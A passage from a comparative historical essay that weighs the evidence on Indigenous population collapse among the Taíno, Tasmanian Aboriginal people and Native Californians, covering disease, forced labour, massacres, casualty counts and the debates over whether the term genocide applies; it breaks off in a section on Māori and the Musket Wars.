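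Given the letter, the fleet could have carried smallpox, but the ships left Cádiz on 25 September and took about two months to reach Hispaniola. No patient would have stayed infectious that long, so the virus would have needed to pass between several people on board or survive in clothing. Cook thinks there were probably enough young Europeans without immunity to keep it spreading. He acknowledges that nobody has found a document mentioning smallpox among the Taíno in 1493 or 1494.

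Other diagnoses are just as uncertain. The historian Francisco Guerra proposed that pigs from the Canary Islands brought swine influenza. Cook called this plausible in *Born to Die*, but by 2002 he thought the evidence was inadequate, partly because early descriptions do not mention catarrh. He thinks typhus is unlikely to have spread widely among the Taíno, who bathed often and wore few clothes that could carry lice. Malaria and dysentery are also possible.

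Testimony from the 1517 inquiry is more useful for testing the labour explanation. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a Spanish official, said that Taíno women married to Spaniards ate well and did no hard work, yet most had died. He also said that Taíno in villages without mines died as often as miners. If he was right, mining and hunger cannot account for all the deaths. But he wanted to make encomiendas permanent, so he had a reason to play down their harm. Pedro Mexía, a Franciscan, predicted instead that 20,000 Taíno would become 100,000 in twenty years if they were free, but fewer than 2,000 if they stayed under the encomienda. Growth to 100,000 would have required an increase of about 8 per cent a year, which is biologically impossible.

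Cook makes a strong case that sickness was common from 1493 onwards, but he does not establish that it spread as a virgin-soil epidemic. At least half the Europeans on the island may have died in the first three years, and more than 1,000 of Ovando's 2,500 colonists died soon after arriving. These people had grown up with Old World diseases, so bad water, exhaustion and hunger could evidently kill huge numbers of people who had no special lack of immunity. Cook himself blames a combination of overwork, malnutrition, disease and armed conflict.

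### Reséndez on slavery

Andrés Reséndez, a historian of Indigenous slavery, gives disease a smaller role. According to The Common Reader's review *Hidden Servitude*, he argues that enslavement, kidnapping and killing were the main causes, because the population had already fallen to 26,000 before anyone reported smallpox. The review gives a starting population of 3 million, but his explanation is more plausible if the population started in the hundreds of thousands or below.

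Reséndez's evidence on slave raiding does not depend on the starting figure. In a passage that Far Outliers (2025) reproduces, he describes small Spanish crews capturing people across the Caribbean. Their mail stopped arrows tipped with fish bone, and their ships could outrun canoes over long distances. The Crown issued more slaving licences each year from 1514 to 1517, when there were too few Taíno left to meet the demand for gold miners. The number dropped in 1518 and rose sharply in 1519, after smallpox arrived. The earlier rise confirms that labour was scarce before the epidemic. It also meant colonists could replace workers who died, at least for a while, so they had one less reason to keep the Taíno alive.

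Forced labour and its effects are the best-supported explanation for why Taíno society had broken down by 1514, though disease probably caused a large share of the deaths. Smallpox then struck people who had little chance of recovering.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be microbial DNA from graves securely dated to between 1493 and 1518. Finding smallpox in several places would vindicate Cook, but its absence would prove less, because influenza and measles viruses rarely survive in old bones. The age and sex of the dead could also help, since a sudden epidemic kills people of all ages, while mining should have killed mainly adult men.

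If smallpox had swept the island in 1493, Taíno over 25 who survived it would have been immune in the 1518–19 epidemic, so the ages of those who died then would provide another test. Historians could also compare the 1510 and 1514 counts by district. Steeper losses in mining districts would support Livi Bacci, while similar losses everywhere would support Vázquez de Ayllón's testimony.

More ancient genomes from people who died in the interior and the west shortly before 1492 would improve the estimate of the starting population. Modern DNA is less helpful. *Genetic identification of a common collagen disease in Puerto Ricans* found that the effective size of the island's population was smallest about 12 generations ago, but that estimate combines Indigenous, European and African ancestors, so it does not measure how many Taíno died.

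### Survival and Taíno identity today

Some Taíno escaped to the mountains, where food was hard to find. A cacique named Enriquillo led a revolt in the Bahoruco mountains from 1519 until 1533, when the Spaniards made peace and recognised his followers' freedom. Many other survivors had children with Europeans and Africans.

Fernandes and colleagues estimate that Indigenous ancestry now averages about 14 per cent in Puerto Rico, 6 per cent in the Dominican Republic and 4 per cent in Cuba. Some of it could come from captives whom colonists brought from the mainland. But the researchers also found a previously unknown maternal lineage in ancient Caribbean people and in a living Puerto Rican, which adds to the mitochondrial evidence of local descent. In an earlier study described by Smithsonian Magazine, the genome of a woman who lived in the Bahamas between the eighth and tenth centuries also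 helped to challenge the belief that the Taíno had died out.

People in Puerto Rico, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and the United States identify as Taíno today. Many point to family histories and to farming, healing and craft traditions that rural communities passed down but colonial censuses did not record. Critics regard much of the movement as a modern revival and doubt that any separate community continued without a break. Supporters reply that the apparent break reflects how colonial officials kept records. Some critics also worry that celebrating Taíno ancestry can obscure African ancestry, which is larger on average in all three Caribbean populations.

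DNA evidence cannot settle this argument. Fernandes and colleagues, who discussed their results with Indigenous Caribbean communities before publishing them, caution that genetics alone cannot define identity. Someone may have Taíno ancestors without identifying as Taíno, and a community may preserve Taíno traditions regardless of its members' genetic test results.

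## War, removal and disease in Tasmania

Nobody recorded a smallpox epidemic in Tasmania, yet its Aboriginal people suffered losses as severe as those of the Taíno. Most estimates put their population between 3,000 and 7,000 when the British settled the island, which they called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. The historian Lyndall Ryan prefers the higher figure. By the mid-1830s about 200 survivors had gone into exile on Flinders Island, in the strait between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. A smaller number, mostly women and their children, lived with sealers or settlers. The population had fallen by about nine-tenths or more in roughly thirty years.

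### Sealers, sheep and soldiers

Seal hunters were working the islands of Bass Strait by about 1800. Some traded with coastal bands for women's labour, and others abducted women. Truganini, who was born on Bruny Island in about 1812, later said that men from a ship stabbed her mother to death and that a sealing boat carried off her sister. She said two timber workers then murdered two young men of her people while rowing them across a channel (quoted in Clements, 2013, *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land*).

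Between 1817 and 1824 the colony's population rose from about 2,000 to 12,600, and settlers with large land grants spread sheep across the open grasslands of the east, where Aboriginal bands hunted. Many newcomers were convict shepherds who lived in remote huts. European women were scarce, and Clements considers colonial men's pursuit of Aboriginal women a key source of violence. Colonists later fought out of revenge and self-defence too. Aboriginal people fought to resist the invasion, avenge the wrongs done to them, and take food and blankets.

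The Black War followed, and Clements dates it from 1824 to 1831. It consisted of hundreds of ambushes. Aboriginal bands attacked colonists' huts by day, and colonists attacked Aboriginal camps by night.

In November 1828 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law, which allowed soldiers in the settled districts to shoot Aboriginal people who resisted them. From early 1830 he offered £5 for each adult captured alive and £2 for each child. That October about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts formed the Black Line, a human chain meant to drive the remaining Aboriginal bands onto a peninsula in the south-east. Over several weeks they killed two people and captured two others.

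George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, removed far more people by negotiation. He travelled with Aboriginal guides, Truganini among them, who hoped to save the survivors. On the last day of 1831 he persuaded Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, two of the main resistance leaders, to stop fighting. Historians disagree about what he promised them. In 1846 exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they were not prisoners and had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur. In the west, where few colonists lived, Robinson increasingly used threats and force.

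Most of the exiles lived at Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island where officials tried to turn them into Christian farmers. Respiratory diseases killed many of them, and few children were born. In 1847 the government moved the 47 remaining residents to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

### Counting the dead

The number of colonists killed is fairly certain, because survivors had good reason to report attacks. Clements catalogued every recorded violent incident he could find and counted at least 450 casualties among the colonists, about half of them deaths.

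Aboriginal deaths are much harder to count, since colonists who killed people in their camps at night often kept quiet about it. Clements estimates about 600 deaths, allowing for unrecorded killings, while Ryan estimates closer to 900. She compared official papers, newspapers, diaries and later recollections, looking especially for massacres, which she defines as the killing of six or more undefended people in one operation. UQP's page for Clements's later book, *The Black War*, gives a figure of 1,000 violent Aboriginal deaths, which may include deaths in fighting between bands.

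A cruder method multiplies colonial deaths by a fixed ratio. According to So That We Remember's *December 14*, the historians Henry Reynolds and Richard Broome suggested that ten Aboriginal people died for every European on Australia's frontiers, though Broome thought the ratio might be as low as four to one in Tasmania. If about 220 colonists died, a ratio of four to one gives about 880 Aboriginal deaths, close to Ryan's estimate. A ratio of ten to one gives about 2,200, which is hard to believe if only 3,000 or 4,000 people lived on the island in 1803 and many of them had died before the war.

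Keith Windschuttle, in *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002), accepted only about 120 killings. He counted a death only if he found a record he considered plausible. He also checked other historians' footnotes and accused Ryan, Reynolds and others of inventing or misusing evidence. According to The Conversation's *Noted works*, he believed they wanted to replace the story of a peaceful Australian past with a shameful one.

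Windschuttle's critics replied in *Whitewash* (2003), a collection edited by the political writer Robert Manne. Ryan admitted some mistakes in her references but said that other documents supported her claims. James Boyce argued that Windschuttle had used too narrow a range of sources. Ian McFarlane and Phillip Tardif defended the evidence for particular massacres. They thought he had dismissed this evidence because it did not suit his case.

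One of these was at Cape Grim in the north-west, where four shepherds are thought to have killed about 30 Aboriginal people in February 1828. Arthur did not hear of it for almost two years. If a massacre of that size could stay hidden for so long, many smaller killings probably never reached the archives. Boyce later argued that officials compiled their main file on the war to justify martial law, and so focused on attacks against colonists. The University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014) says Windschuttle took this file more or less at face value.

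Windschuttle was right to check the footnotes, and some of the errors he found were real. But his total of 120 killings is best read as a minimum, because it counts only those that colonists recorded and he believed. Even this minimum would be more than 6 per cent of the island's Aboriginal population, which he put at fewer than 2,000.

### Violence, disease and missing children

Even the higher counts leave most of the population loss unexplained. Clements's figure of 600 deaths is 15 to 20 per cent of a starting population of 3,000 to 4,000, and Ryan's figure of 900 is about 13 per cent of 7,000. Killings before 1824, abductions, hunger, fighting between bands, disease and fewer births must account for the rest.

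Windschuttle blamed the decline of the Aboriginal population on introduced diseases and Aboriginal men's mistreatment of women. Clements accepts that some men were violent towards their wives, but he finds mistreatment absurd as an explanation because Tasmanian society had lasted for some 34,000 years. He also cites many colonial descriptions of devoted couples and parents.

The evidence for disease is much better. Robinson described deadly outbreaks on Bruny Island in 1829 and at Macquarie Harbour in 1833, before the worst losses at Wybalenna. In all three places colonists had gathered Aboriginal people together, which suggests that confinement made disease deadlier. But these were also places where Robinson or a doctor could record the outbreaks, and epidemics among bands that avoided colonists would have left no such record.

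The war made it very difficult to raise children. Bands lost women to sealers and stockmen, and had to keep moving, often at night and in the cold. Several colonists reported that parents killed infants whose crying might give away a camp. Much of this testimony is second-hand, but Clements thinks the practice probably became relatively common during the war. When Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta gave up fighting, their combined party had 16 men, nine women and one child.

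Wybalenna is the best evidence that a people could dwindle without further massacres. If all 200 exiles had arrived in 1833, a fall to 47 by 1847 would mean an average loss of about 10 per cent a year. Livi Bacci's figures for Hispaniola before smallpox imply the same rate, but the exiles at Wybalenna had rations and a doctor, and nobody worked them to death in mines. Violence therefore seems the main cause of the collapse in the east during the war, while disease and the shortage of births explain the later decline at Wybalenna.

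### Was it genocide?

Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, so historians disagree partly about whose intentions matter. Some settlers openly called for extermination, and colonists killed whole camps, including women and children. No court convicted a colonist of murdering an Aboriginal person. But Clements describes a war fought mostly by separate parties who knew little of what was happening elsewhere, and many of their members wanted revenge or feared for their lives. A shared aim is therefore hard to prove, though particular massacres could still have had a genocidal purpose.

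In his proclamation of martial law, Arthur told colonists to use weapons only as a last resort and to spare women and children. In 1830 the colonial secretary in London, Sir George Murray, warned him that any policy aimed at the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave an "indelible stain" on Britain's reputation. Reynolds used the phrase as the title of a 2001 book, in which he concluded that the government had not set out to destroy the Aboriginal people. Ryan's chronology partly fits his conclusion. She agrees with Boyce that colonists killed most of the Aboriginal victims before martial law began, though more colonists died while it was in force.

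Tom Lawson reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Last Man: A British Genocide in Tasmania* (2014). He holds the British government responsible for colonising the island, removing its people and trying to erase their way of life. Boyce uses the term "ethnic cleansing" for the removals from the west, where the bands posed little threat to colonists.

The removals are the strongest part of the case against the government, because officials planned them and kept the exiles at Wybalenna while they were dying. Yet Arthur seems to have hoped the exiles would survive as Christians, and the Genocide Convention does not cover an aim of destroying only a people's culture. Some of the settlers' violence is therefore easier to call genocidal than the policy of Arthur's government. This difference is to be expected if, as Adhikari found, colonial states joined in the violence to the extent that settlers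 controlled them.

### Why the toolkit was small

Europeans regarded the Tasmanians as the simplest society they had met, and Diamond used the Tasmanians' loss of techniques to illustrate the harm of isolation. Henrich (2004) modelled this idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. He argues that Tasmanians had the same mental abilities as anyone else but too few people to learn from.

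In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a lucky mistake or a good experiment occasionally produces a better one. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Here *N* is the number of people who learn the skill from one another, and ln *N* is its natural logarithm. The most common result of copying falls short of the original by *α*, so *α* is larger for skills that are harder to learn. *β* measures how much the copies vary. Euler's constant, 0.577, comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich uses to model the results of copying.

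Two invented skills illustrate what happens when rising seas cut a group of 4,000 learners down to 1,000.

| Skill | *α* | *β* | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn | 8 | 1 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| Easier to learn | 6 | 1 | +2.87 | +1.48 |

The easier skill keeps improving in both groups. The harder skill improves only with more than about 1,670 learners, so it improves in the large group and decays in the small one. Henrich estimates that 4,000 Tasmanians would have included only 800 to 1,000 learners of a typical skill, because men and women did different work and he excludes children.

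He thinks this matches the archaeology, in which stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. He thinks climate is a poor explanation, because the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America, had bows, nets and sewn clothing. They were also more numerous than the Tasmanians and kept in contact with their neighbours to the north.

Read (2006) replies in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* that Tasmanian tools were adequate for their tasks. He thinks skills are more likely to disappear when people change how they get food than when they run short of experts. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. In their simulations, population size had no such effect if children learned only from a parent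 or copied the majority.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, replies that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time, skills improve or decay more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. This is a good reply as long as people sometimes copy the best person, and plenty of evidence suggests they do.

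The Tasmanian evidence is harder to defend. The model predicts that hard skills will disappear first, but Vaesen and colleagues point out that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that these needed little more than breaking a bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians went on making bark canoes and woven baskets, which are much more difficult.

Henrich contrasted about 24 Tasmanian tools with hundreds on the mainland. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) traced the mainland figure to a rough guess for several peoples combined. In a comparable count of food-getting tools, Tasmanians had 11 and four other Aboriginal peoples had 11 to 16 each. Researchers also dispute whether Tasmanians ever gave up fishing.

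Tests elsewhere have had mixed results. Six of the eight studies that Collard and colleagues reviewed found no link between population size and complexity after accounting for other causes, such as the risk of running out of food. Henrich and colleagues object that counting only one group's members leaves out the neighbours they learn from. In an experiment with paper planes, described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, designs improved when people had one earlier plane-maker to learn from but not when they had two or four. Isolation may still cause a society to lose some of its skills, but Tasmania is a weak example of this.

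### Spears against muskets

The small toolkit did not make Tasmanians easy to defeat. Their main weapons were one-piece wooden spears, clubs and stones. A colonist's musket often failed in the wet and took perhaps half a minute to reload after each shot, enough time for a warrior to throw several spears. Bands watched isolated huts, waited until the men had separated or fired their guns, then attacked and disappeared into country they knew far better than their pursuers did. They also set fire to huts and crops.

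Three or four Aboriginal people died for every colonist killed, by Clements's and Ryan's estimates. At Omdurman, the Mahdists lost more than 200 men for every one of Kitchener's, though they had a state, an army and many rifles. Fighting in small groups on familiar ground evidently mattered more than how advanced the weapons were.

The Tasmanians could not replace their losses. The deaths of about 220 colonists barely affected a colony that had grown by more than 10,000 people in seven years, while every band that lost its young adults came closer to collapse. The colonists' night attacks were also effective because the Tasmanians needed campfires to keep warm. As in Mexico, reinforcements from overseas helped the invaders survive defeats that their opponents could not.

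### After Truganini

Truganini died in Hobart in 1876, and colonists wrongly announced that the Tasmanian people had died with her. Families descended from Aboriginal women and sealers were living on the Bass Strait islands, where they hunted muttonbirds and made shell necklaces. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna in 1834, had many children and recorded Aboriginal songs on wax cylinders before her death in 1905. The *Westlake papers* contain interviews from 1908 to 1910 with her family and other descendants of Aboriginal women.

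Many Tasmanian Aboriginal people now call themselves Palawa. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Some of them have ancestors from the mainland, and the community disagrees about who should count as Tasmanian Aboriginal. Community members have revived a language, palawa kani, from surviving words and colonial records. The state began returning land in 1995, including Oyster Cove and Risdon Cove, the site of the first British settlement.

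Arthur came to regard the lack of a treaty as a fatal error, and Britain signed one with Māori in 1840. In 2021 a report to the Tasmanian government by Kate Warner and Tim McCormack recommended truth-telling and a treaty. Victoria passed Australia's first treaty legislation in October 2025, but Together for Treaty's *Sign the Pledge* reports that the state's new premier plans to scrap the treaty.

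More recent steps concern particular pieces of land. NITV's *A historic vote could start Tasmania's first handback of local government land* (2026) reported in July that Hobart City Council was about to vote on returning a small area of parkland. In August, an Aboriginal corporation and a wind farm formalised access to a culturally significant site in the north-east. *Reciprocal benefit in partnership between Aboriginal corporation and Tasmanian wind farm* (Morse, 2026) describes the eventual return of the site's freehold title as a long-term aim.

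## California's Native peoples under Spain, Mexico and the United States

Tasmania had a single coloniser, but three governments ruled California in turn: Spain from 1769, Mexico from 1821 and the United States from 1846. The climate and Native societies stayed broadly the same at each change of government, so historians can compare the regimes without also comparing different peoples. Most of these peoples lived in small communities and relied on acorns, fish and game.

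### Cook's population series

Sherburne Cook, who helped produce the 8 million estimate for Hispaniola, also compiled the standard figures for California. The table shows his estimates and the average yearly fall they imply. Several of the estimates are reported in Ostler's *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era* (2021).

| Period | Government | Native population | Average fall per year |
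|---|---|---|---|
| 1769–1845 | Spain, then Mexico | 310,000 to 150,000 | 1% |
| 1845–1850 | United States from 1846 | 150,000 to 100,000 | 8% |
| 1850–1860 | United States | 100,000 to 35,000 | 10% |
| 1860–1870 | United States | 35,000 to 30,000 | 1.5% |
| 1870–1900 | United States | 30,000 to under 20,000 | At least 1.3% |

Between 1845 and 1870 the population fell by an average of 6.2 per cent a year, fast enough to halve it every eleven years, compared with more than seventy years at the earlier rate.

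The figure for 1769 is the least certain. In 1925 Alfred Kroeber put the original population at about 133,000. If Cook's starting figure is too high, the decline under Spain and Mexico was slower than the table suggests, and the contrast with the American period is greater. The later figures are uncertain too. Census takers found 16,277 Native people in 1880, when Cook's estimate was 20,000. Hurtado (2013), in a review of *Murder State*, puts the population at the end of the century at about a tenth of its original size, which would be about 31,000 if Cook's starting figure is right.

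The main dispute is about the size of the population in 1850. The historian Gary Clayton Anderson accepts an estimate of 150,000 for 1845 but thinks only about 35,000 people were left in 1851, because malaria and other diseases had killed most of the rest. His figures imply a fall of more than 21 per cent a year until 1851 and little more than 1 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. If he is right, the population collapsed before most of the militia campaigns.

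Ostler checked the army surveys and treaty reports that Anderson used and found that Anderson had treated partial counts as complete. One officer's figure of 4,000, for example, covered the floor of the San Joaquin Valley but not the people in the surrounding hills. Anderson also concluded that no Achumawi or Atsugewi lived in the north-east because two officers had not seen any, though descendants of both peoples belong to the Pit River Tribe today. In November 1852 the federal superintendent of Indian affairs in California estimated the state's Native population at 75,000 to 100,000. Cook's figure for 1850 is therefore much more credible than Anderson's for 1851.

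### Missions, ranches and malaria

Spanish Franciscans founded their first California mission in 1769 and eventually ran a chain of 21 near the coast. Baptised people farmed, herded and built for the missions. They could not leave without permission, and soldiers pursued those who ran away. Friars locked unmarried women and girls in crowded dormitories at night, which helped infections spread. Syphilis and gonorrhoea, which cause stillbirths and infertility, also became common. Deaths usually outnumbered births, so the missions needed a steady supply of new converts to keep going.

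*The Savages Were in the Way*, an extract from the historian Benjamin Madley's book *An American Genocide*, reports about 62,600 deaths at or near the missions. Some of these people would have died in the same years anyway, so the missions cannot account for most of the Native population's fall of 160,000 before 1846. Scholars still disagree about how to judge the missions. Two Franciscan historians defended them, while Rupert and Jeannette Costo called them genocidal.

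In the 1830s the Mexican government took the missions away from the friars. It had promised some of the land to the Native residents, but ranching families acquired most of it. Many former mission residents went to work for the ranchers, often for little more than food and clothing.

The worst recorded epidemic of the Mexican period struck mainly in the interior, where Mexico had little control. Fur trappers from Oregon probably brought the malaria that killed thousands of people in the Central Valley in 1833. US Deadly Events' *1829-1833 — Epidemic/malaria* lists estimates of the deaths in California that range from about 4,500 to 70,000. Cook gave the 4,500 figure and later estimated more than 20,000. If his higher figure is right, this epidemic caused about an eighth of the decline in California's Native population between 1769 and 1845, among people whom no colonist was forcing to work.

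### The gold rush

Workers at a sawmill found gold in January 1848. The non-Native population grew from about 7,300 in 1845 to 93,000 in 1850 and 362,000 in 1860. Mining ruined salmon rivers, and settlers cut down the oaks that supplied acorns, the main source of carbohydrate for many Native communities. Hungry Native people took cattle and horses, and settlers attacked whole villages in retaliation.

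Ostler considers disease the main immediate cause of the population decline after 1850 but, like Jones, argues that colonisation made these diseases far deadlier. Observers reported dysentery, tuberculosis, measles, smallpox and many other illnesses. The reservations could be just as dangerous. In 1859, as many as eight or ten people a day were dying from lack of food and syphilis at a reservation in Round Valley, in northern California.

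### The 1850 Act for the Government and Protection of Indians

California's first legislature passed this law in April 1850, four months before California became a state. Johnston-Dodds (2002), in *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians*, a research report for the state, sets out what it allowed:

- A white landholder could ask a justice of the peace, a local magistrate, to remove Native people from the land.
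- Anyone could obtain custody of a Native child, and the child's earnings, until the age of 18 for boys or 15 for girls. The justice had only to be satisfied that nobody had used force to get the child.
- A justice could declare a Native person without means of support a vagrant and hire him out to the highest bidder for up to four months.
- A white person could pay a convicted Native person's fine and make him work off the debt.
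- No court could convict a white man on the testimony of Native witnesses.

An 1860 amendment let judges bind Native boys under 14 until they were 25, girls until they were 21, and adults for ten years. The state's apprenticeship law for other children, by contrast, required employers to send them to school for three months a year and let a court cancel the contract if the employer was cruel.

The custody rules formally covered only children who had not been taken by force, but they created a market for kidnapped ones. In 1862 a newspaper in Mendocino County reported that kidnappers were selling children for $30 to $150 and that some were said to murder the adults of a village first. Robert Heizer and Alan Almquist examined 114 indentures from one northern county, dated 1860 to 1863. Of the 110 people whose ages they found, 49 were between seven and twelve. Cook estimated that kidnappers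 took 3,000 to 4,000 children between 1852 and 1867. The kidnappings separated families and left fewer young people to become parents in their own communities.

The legislature repealed the indenture provisions in 1863, but the practice continued for some time. Other parts of the Act remained law until 1937.

### Paying for expeditions

The Act also let justices have villages that disobeyed the law "reasonably chastised". Johnston-Dodds traces the policy of paying militias to attack Native communities partly to this phrase. In January 1851 Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature to expect "a war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct, which he called painful but inevitable.

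Claims for the expeditions of the 1850s came to $1,293,179. Volunteers could therefore expect the state to pay them for campaigns that also cleared land for settlers. California then sought repayment from the federal government. For expeditions between 1854 and 1859, it claimed $449,606 and Congress paid $229,988, about half. Federal officials objected to the high rates of pay.

Walter Jarboe led one of these forces, the Eel River Rangers, against the Yuki around Round Valley in 1859. He told Governor John Weller that "nothing short of extermination" would rid the country of the Yuki. Weller warned him not to wage a war of extermination against a whole tribe, but let him continue for several months and thanked him when disbanding the force. Jarboe claimed to have killed 283 warriors. A federal agent reported that he killed people of every age and both sexes, so the total may have been higher.

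### Eighteen treaties

Federal commissioners negotiated 18 treaties with Native communities in 1851 and 1852. According to *What California owes for Native land* (Herrera, 2026), 119 representatives signed them in return for 19 reservations covering about 7,488,000 acres, or 7.5 per cent of the state. California's legislature mostly opposed the treaties. The US Senate refused to ratify them and kept them secret until 1905.

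Congress instead provided seven temporary reservations totalling no more than 125,000 acres, less than 2 per cent of what the treaties had promised. By the late 1860s the government had abandoned all but two. Native Californians eventually won compensation in federal court, though they could not choose their own lawyers. A settlement in 1953 reportedly paid about 33,000 people $150 each.

### How many people did colonists kill?

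Madley estimates that non-Native people killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873. He spent about a decade recording killings one by one from army records, newspapers and other sources, and told Newsweek that he had used conservative estimates. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* describes his nearly 200 pages of appendices, which list each incident with its sources, so other historians can check it.

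The range is wide partly because witnesses disagreed about how many people died in the same attack. After the army attacked a Pomo community at Clear Lake in 1850, its commander reported at least 60 dead and thought the number might exceed 100. Madley suggests the toll could have been as high as 800, based on the recollections of a man who arrived with a later party. Ostler finds a large part of that figure highly implausible. But Madley could not list attacks that left no record, so even his lower total may miss many deaths.

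Cook had earlier counted 4,556 killings between 1847 and 1865. Anderson puts the total at about 2,000 but does not explain how he reached that figure. Madley's count is the best documented.

His figures equal only 8 to 13 per cent of the fall from 150,000 people to 30,000. Spread evenly over the period, they come to between 350 and 600 deaths a year, which a healthy population of 150,000 could have replaced. But the killing was concentrated in particular places. In 1860, settlers killed at least 153 of the roughly 800 Wiyot of Humboldt Bay in coordinated attacks. An army captain reported in May 1859 that settlers had killed about 600 Yuki in the previous year, when officials thought 3,000 lived in the area. Each people lost about a fifth of its members in these killings. Survivors who fled such attacks often lost their food stores, which made hunger and disease more likely.

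### Genocide or ethnic cleansing?

Madley argues that the treatment of California's Native peoples meets the UN definition of genocide. In the Truthout interview *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, he says that the perpetrators showed an intent to destroy Native groups and committed all five acts listed in the Genocide Convention. The killings included more than 370 massacres. The convention applies to private individuals as well as officials. It requires an intent to destroy a group, but the motive need not be racial hatred, so it also covers people who set out to destroy a group in order to take its land.

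Anderson prefers the term "ethnic cleansing", by which he means the deportation or forcible transfer of a population. He considers this a crime but not genocide. He argues that most tribes survived, disease caused most of the deaths, far fewer people were murdered than in recognised genocides, and neither government had a policy of killing every Native person. ICT's *A Strange Case of Genocide Denied* objects to his claim that ethnic cleansing had much to do with Native survival.

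Some of these arguments are weak. A genocide can leave survivors, and a small people can be destroyed by a small number of deaths. Anderson also says that no state body supported the killers, but California paid for the militias. His point about policy is better, because two pieces of evidence are hard to fit into a single official plan of destruction: Weller's warning to Jarboe, and an army order, quoted by the North Coast Journal, to hang captured fighters but spare women and children.

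Intent also complicates some of the other charges. Stealing children resembles the fifth act in the convention, but many kidnappers wanted money and may not have cared what happened to the group. Ostler would count deaths from disease as part of a genocide because they were a predictable result of taking the land. Madley's test is narrower because he accepts that perpetrators must have consciously desired a group's destruction.

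The historian Michael Magliari limits genocide to campaigns of extermination, and still finds that some communities suffered it, especially in the north. The case for using the term is strongest for peoples such as the Yuki, whose attackers stated their aim and then received public money. The term fits less well as a description of everything that happened in the state, but "ethnic cleansing" is too narrow to cover the massacres and forced labour.

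### What changed along with the government

The Native population shrank about six times as fast in the first 25 years of American rule as it had under Spain and Mexico. This fits the settler-colonial argument, since missions and ranches needed Native workers, while most newcomers after 1848 wanted land and gold. Legal protection also weakened. John C. Frémont, one of California's first senators, told the Senate in 1850 that Spanish law had given Indians stronger property rights than the United States gave its own tribes. He said this while proposing a bill to end Indian claims in California's goldfields.

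But the number of colonists changed at the same time. California had about twenty Native people for every newcomer in 1845 and about ten newcomers for every Native person in 1860. Mexico never had to govern a gold rush, and nobody knows whether it would have protected Native communities from one. Spanish and Mexican colonists also controlled little beyond the coast, so the slow average decline before 1846 includes many people who seldom met a colonist and is weak evidence of how safe life was inside a mission.

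The timing is another reason not to attribute too much of the decline to the 1850 Act. By Cook's figures, the population fell by 120,000 between 1845 and 1870, and 50,000 of that loss had occurred by 1850, before the law could have had much effect. Disease alone does not explain the acceleration well either, because coastal peoples had lived with European infections for decades, though some northern communities may have first encountered them during the gold rush.

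The evidence that institutions made matters worse is more specific. Public money paid for expeditions, courts gave buyers custody of stolen children, and the ban on Native testimony made it difficult to punish killers. Comparing districts with similar numbers of settlers but different levels of militia activity would give a better estimate of how many deaths these policies added.

### Survival and the state's apology

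Native communities survived throughout California, some on reservations and others on ranches, in towns or in remote parts of their homelands. Their numbers grew again in the twentieth century. The 33,000 people who received payments in the 1950s outnumbered the Native population that Cook gives for 1900. AP reported in 2019 that California had the largest share of the country's American Indians, though many belong to nations from other states.

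In June 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom formally apologised for the state's violence, mistreatment and neglect. He used the word genocide in his speech, though not in his written order, and said history books should use it too. He also created the California Truth & Healing Council, which Native leaders govern. It has held hearings around the state and collected oral histories, and its final report may recommend reparations. The report was due by January 2025, but the office of the Governor of California (2025) later gave a date of summer 2026.

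In September 2026 Newsom signed a law in which the legislature and courts also apologised and accepted responsibility for atrocities by public officials. Five days later he vetoed two bills that tribes had supported (Henshaw, 2026, *Tribes decry governor’s veto of two bills expanding tribal consultation, religious protections*). One would have required mediation in disputes over water projects, and the other would have let tribes sue to protect religious practices on state land.

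The state has also begun to help tribes recover land. In 2024, 33 tribal nations received grants towards the return of about 38,950 acres (California Strategic Growth Council, 2025). That is roughly 0.5 per cent of the area promised in the unratified treaties. Many tribal nations in the state still have very little land or none.

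## Why some peoples survived and recovered

California's Native nations lost their independence and most of their people but kept their identities. The Mapuche of southern Chile stayed independent until 1883, although epidemics may have killed four-fifths of them. The Māori of New Zealand lost control of their country, but their population is now more than twenty times what it was at its lowest point. A factor that protected a people's independence may therefore have done little to preserve its population or identity.

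### Māori trade, potatoes and muskets

The navigator James Cook reached New Zealand in 1769 and put its population at 100,000, which Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, consider the most realistic estimate. Sealers, whalers and traders followed, but few of them settled, and in 1840 there were still forty Māori for every Pākehā (New Zealander of European descent). Influenza, measles and other new diseases killed many people, but the damage was limited because most Māori lived away from the ports and the pigs and potatoes they had adopted kept them better fed.

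Māori traded food, flax and timber to ships' crews for muskets. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* reports that around 1820 a single musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes. Early muskets were unreliable. When the northern tribe Ngāpuhi first used them in battle, in about 1807, Ngāti Whātua overwhelmed Ngāpuhi with traditional weapons. Ngāpuhi kept buying muskets, and in 1821 their leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 and began leading large armies against tribes that had few or none.

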